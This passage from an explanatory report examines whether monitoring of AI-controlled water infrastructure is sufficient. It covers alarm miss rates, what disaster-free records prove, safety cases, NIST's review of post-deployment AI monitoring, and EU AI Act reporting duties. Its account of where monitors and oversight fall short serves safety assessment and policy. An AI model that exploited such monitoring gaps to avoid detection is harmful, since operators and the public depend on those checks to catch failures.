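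The time an alarm is broken adds to its miss rate. The tank alarm's 300 successful tests support a miss rate of at most 1% while it is working. If it is broken 5% of the time, it could miss about 6% of failures in all. To stay within 1%, the company could run 600 seeded faults instead, which would support a miss rate of at most 0.5% while the alarm is working. It could also test the alarm completely every month, so that the time it is broken would add only 0.4%.

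### What a quiet year shows

A record without disasters is weak evidence that they are rare. After T years without one, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/T a year. One such year is compatible with up to about three disasters a year, and ten such years with up to about one every three years. An operator would need about 300 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one every 100 years.

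A single year without a disaster hardly helps anyone tell a dangerous design from a safe one. A design that causes a disaster every 20 years on average has a 95% chance of getting through a given year without one, and a design that causes a disaster every 1,000 years has a 99.9% chance.

Operators could combine their records. K-water has 43 AI-operated plants, so seven years would produce about 300 plant-years. But if the plants share models, a single fault could affect many of them at once, and their records would be much weaker evidence than records from 43 independent plants. Records from before a software update may also describe a different system, a problem that affects seeded-fault tests too. Finally, a record with no disasters is evidence only about the kinds of disaster the monitoring could have detected, and weeks of slightly underchlorinated water are much easier to miss than an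 overflow.

Near misses provide more information than actual losses of supply because there are more of them. Suppose the water company has 20 low-tank events a year, and 1 in 50 ends with customers losing their supply. The company can then expect a loss about once every two and a half years. If low-tank events doubled, it could notice within months, long before it could see a trend in the losses. However, the 1-in-50 rate is based on past events, and a new AI model might change it.

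### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case combines these measurements, none of which is enough alone, into a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and lists the assumptions that connect them. A reader who disagrees can then point to the step they think is wrong.

For the water company, the main claim might be that if the AI pumps too little, staff will act before the tank reaches its fire reserve in 99 of 100 cases. The argument could have five parts:

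| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm detects the falling level | 600 seeded faults, all caught | A real case that it missed |
| The alarm comes early enough | Times recorded in those tests | A tank that drains faster than any in the tests |
| Staff are not overloaded | The number of false alarms each week | Alarms that staff closed without checking |
| The alarm is working | Complete monthly tests | A fault that the monthly test cannot find |
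| Staff respond correctly | Override drills | A drill that took too long |

Monitoring is only as reliable as its weakest part. HSE's typical figure for an operator is one wrong response in ten. Even if the alarm misses only 1% of cases, staff would fail to act correctly in about 11%, so the main claim is false. Testing the alarm with another thousand seeded faults could not change this, but switching automatically to the float switches could. The main advantage of writing the argument down is that it shows which part needs improving. A company that looked only at its excellent alarm test results might spend its money on more tests.

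A safety case could also try to prove a broader claim, which Thapa and colleagues call operational trustworthiness. An AI-enabled process is operationally trustworthy if it stays bounded, observable, auditable and recoverable under realistic conditions, including poor telemetry and emergency time pressure. To show this, the company would have to test the alarm with some sensors missing and staff under stress, as well as in normal conditions.

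A safety case can also mislead, because the people who write it usually want to show that the system is safe and may look harder for supporting evidence than for faults in the argument. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". The company should therefore pay someone outside the team to look for faults in the argument. It should also list the events that would invalidate the case, such as a new model version, and restrict the AI after any such event until the team has renewed the evidence.

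### What NIST found

NIST AI 800-4, which the American standards institute published in March 2026, reviews what makes it hard to monitor AI after installation. Rao and colleagues drafted categories of monitoring from an initial 23 papers, with some suggestions from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops with 33 federal employees, 26 invited outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by category and type of difficulty, and the team did the same with excerpts from the literature review, which had grown to 87 papers.

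The six categories cover whether an AI system still does its job, whether its infrastructure provides steady service, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects on society. Several of the difficulties concern sufficiency directly:

- Participants knew of no trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools, and were often unclear about what to measure.
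- They asked whether anyone had established a baseline for normal performance, and how large a deviation should trigger a response.
- They described uncertainty in monitoring results as important but ignored.
- They did not know how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"
- They were unsure what to do with an anomaly after detecting it.

Logs from distributed systems are hard to combine, incident databases use different criteria, and companies have little incentive to report their own incidents. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the review, calls AI monitoring "a vast and fragmented space".

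The review collects what experts find difficult and does not measure how well any monitoring works. It is mainly about generative AI, so it applies better to the water company's repair agent than to the model that sets its pumps. Steady infrastructure service received less attention than most other categories in both the workshops and the papers, and the workshops took place before the incidents of 2026. Still, if more than 200 people from government, industry and universities could not name an accepted standard, an operator is unlikely to find one that settles whether its monitoring is sufficient.

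### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, these include AI safety components in critical infrastructure whose failure could endanger people's life and health. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a separate 2022 directive, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text (2026).

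It is unclear whether an AI that controls pumps is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, counts a component as one if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Its introduction excludes systems meant only for functions such as automation or improving performance, which might describe the water company's AI. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, so an AI that can drain a fire reserve could qualify whatever its purpose.

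The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market or into service, must monitor it after installation. The monitoring must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Under the original Act, the Commission was to prescribe a uniform template for the plan. The amended Act requires it only to issue guidance with a voluntary template, so that providers can adapt their monitoring to their own organisation.

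Providers also have to report serious incidents to national authorities under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. According to the law firm Freshfields, these include incidents that seriously and irreversibly disrupt the management or operation of critical infrastructure. Another firm, Jones Walker, gives deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the incident's type and severity. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have a separate reporting duty. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, their reporting template lists a two-day deadline for incidents that seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure.

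The wording is open to interpretation. If the water company loses its supply for six hours and then restores it, the disruption is serious but perhaps not irreversible. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission asked the public for examples of how the duty to report serious incidents fits with other reporting rules.

The July amendments also moved several dates:

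| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general starting date |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Main duties for AI safety components in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

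Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* confirms December 2027 as the date for critical infrastructure. It is less clear when the monitoring and reporting duties apply, because the amendment postponed only three sections of the Act and these duties are in another part. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, treats them as applying since 2 August 2026 to some AI in regulated products. For systems in critical infrastructure, the exemption for older systems probably matters more. Unless it is intended for public authorities, a system in service before December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. The water company could therefore run its present AI for years without these duties, and might hesitate to improve the design.

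It is also uncertain which incidents companies will have to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but that future incidents may not be covered.

A different EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, already requires makers of connected products, which could include pump controllers, to report severe security incidents. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*.

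### Whether any rule sets a number

None of these reporting deadlines measures detection, because each starts only when a company learns of the incident. In the Medicare case, which EU law did not govern, OpenAI had documented the access by 12 August. If a two-day deadline had started then, Services Australia would have heard almost four weeks sooner. But the deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, and a company that never noticed the access would not have had to report it.

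None of the EU's amended rules, NIST's review, or the guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC sets a maximum miss rate, a minimum detection rate or a limit on false alarms for AI-controlled infrastructure. The EU has also loosened its requirement on staff AI literacy. According to Osborne Clarke, companies once had to ensure a "sufficient level" of literacy as far as they could, but now they have to support its development without having to guarantee any level.

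Some older rules do set numerical limits, but for other things. NERC allows at most 35 days between checks for unauthorized changes, but a company could meet that limit with a check that misses half of those changes. The closest model is IEC's four safety levels for protective systems. At the lowest level, a system may fail at most one in ten times that it has to act, and each further level is ten times stricter. These limits cover the whole path from sensor to valve, so a good sensor alone is not enough to meet them.

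A single limit for all AI monitoring would probably make little sense. Rao and colleagues found that the right measurements depend heavily on how people use a system. Allowing monitors to miss 1% of failures may be far too strict when a failure wastes electricity and far too lax when it involves chlorine. Regulators could instead require each operator to set its own limit for each type of failure and disclose the tests behind it. The water company would then have to publish that its tank alarm had caught none of the five wrong forecasts.
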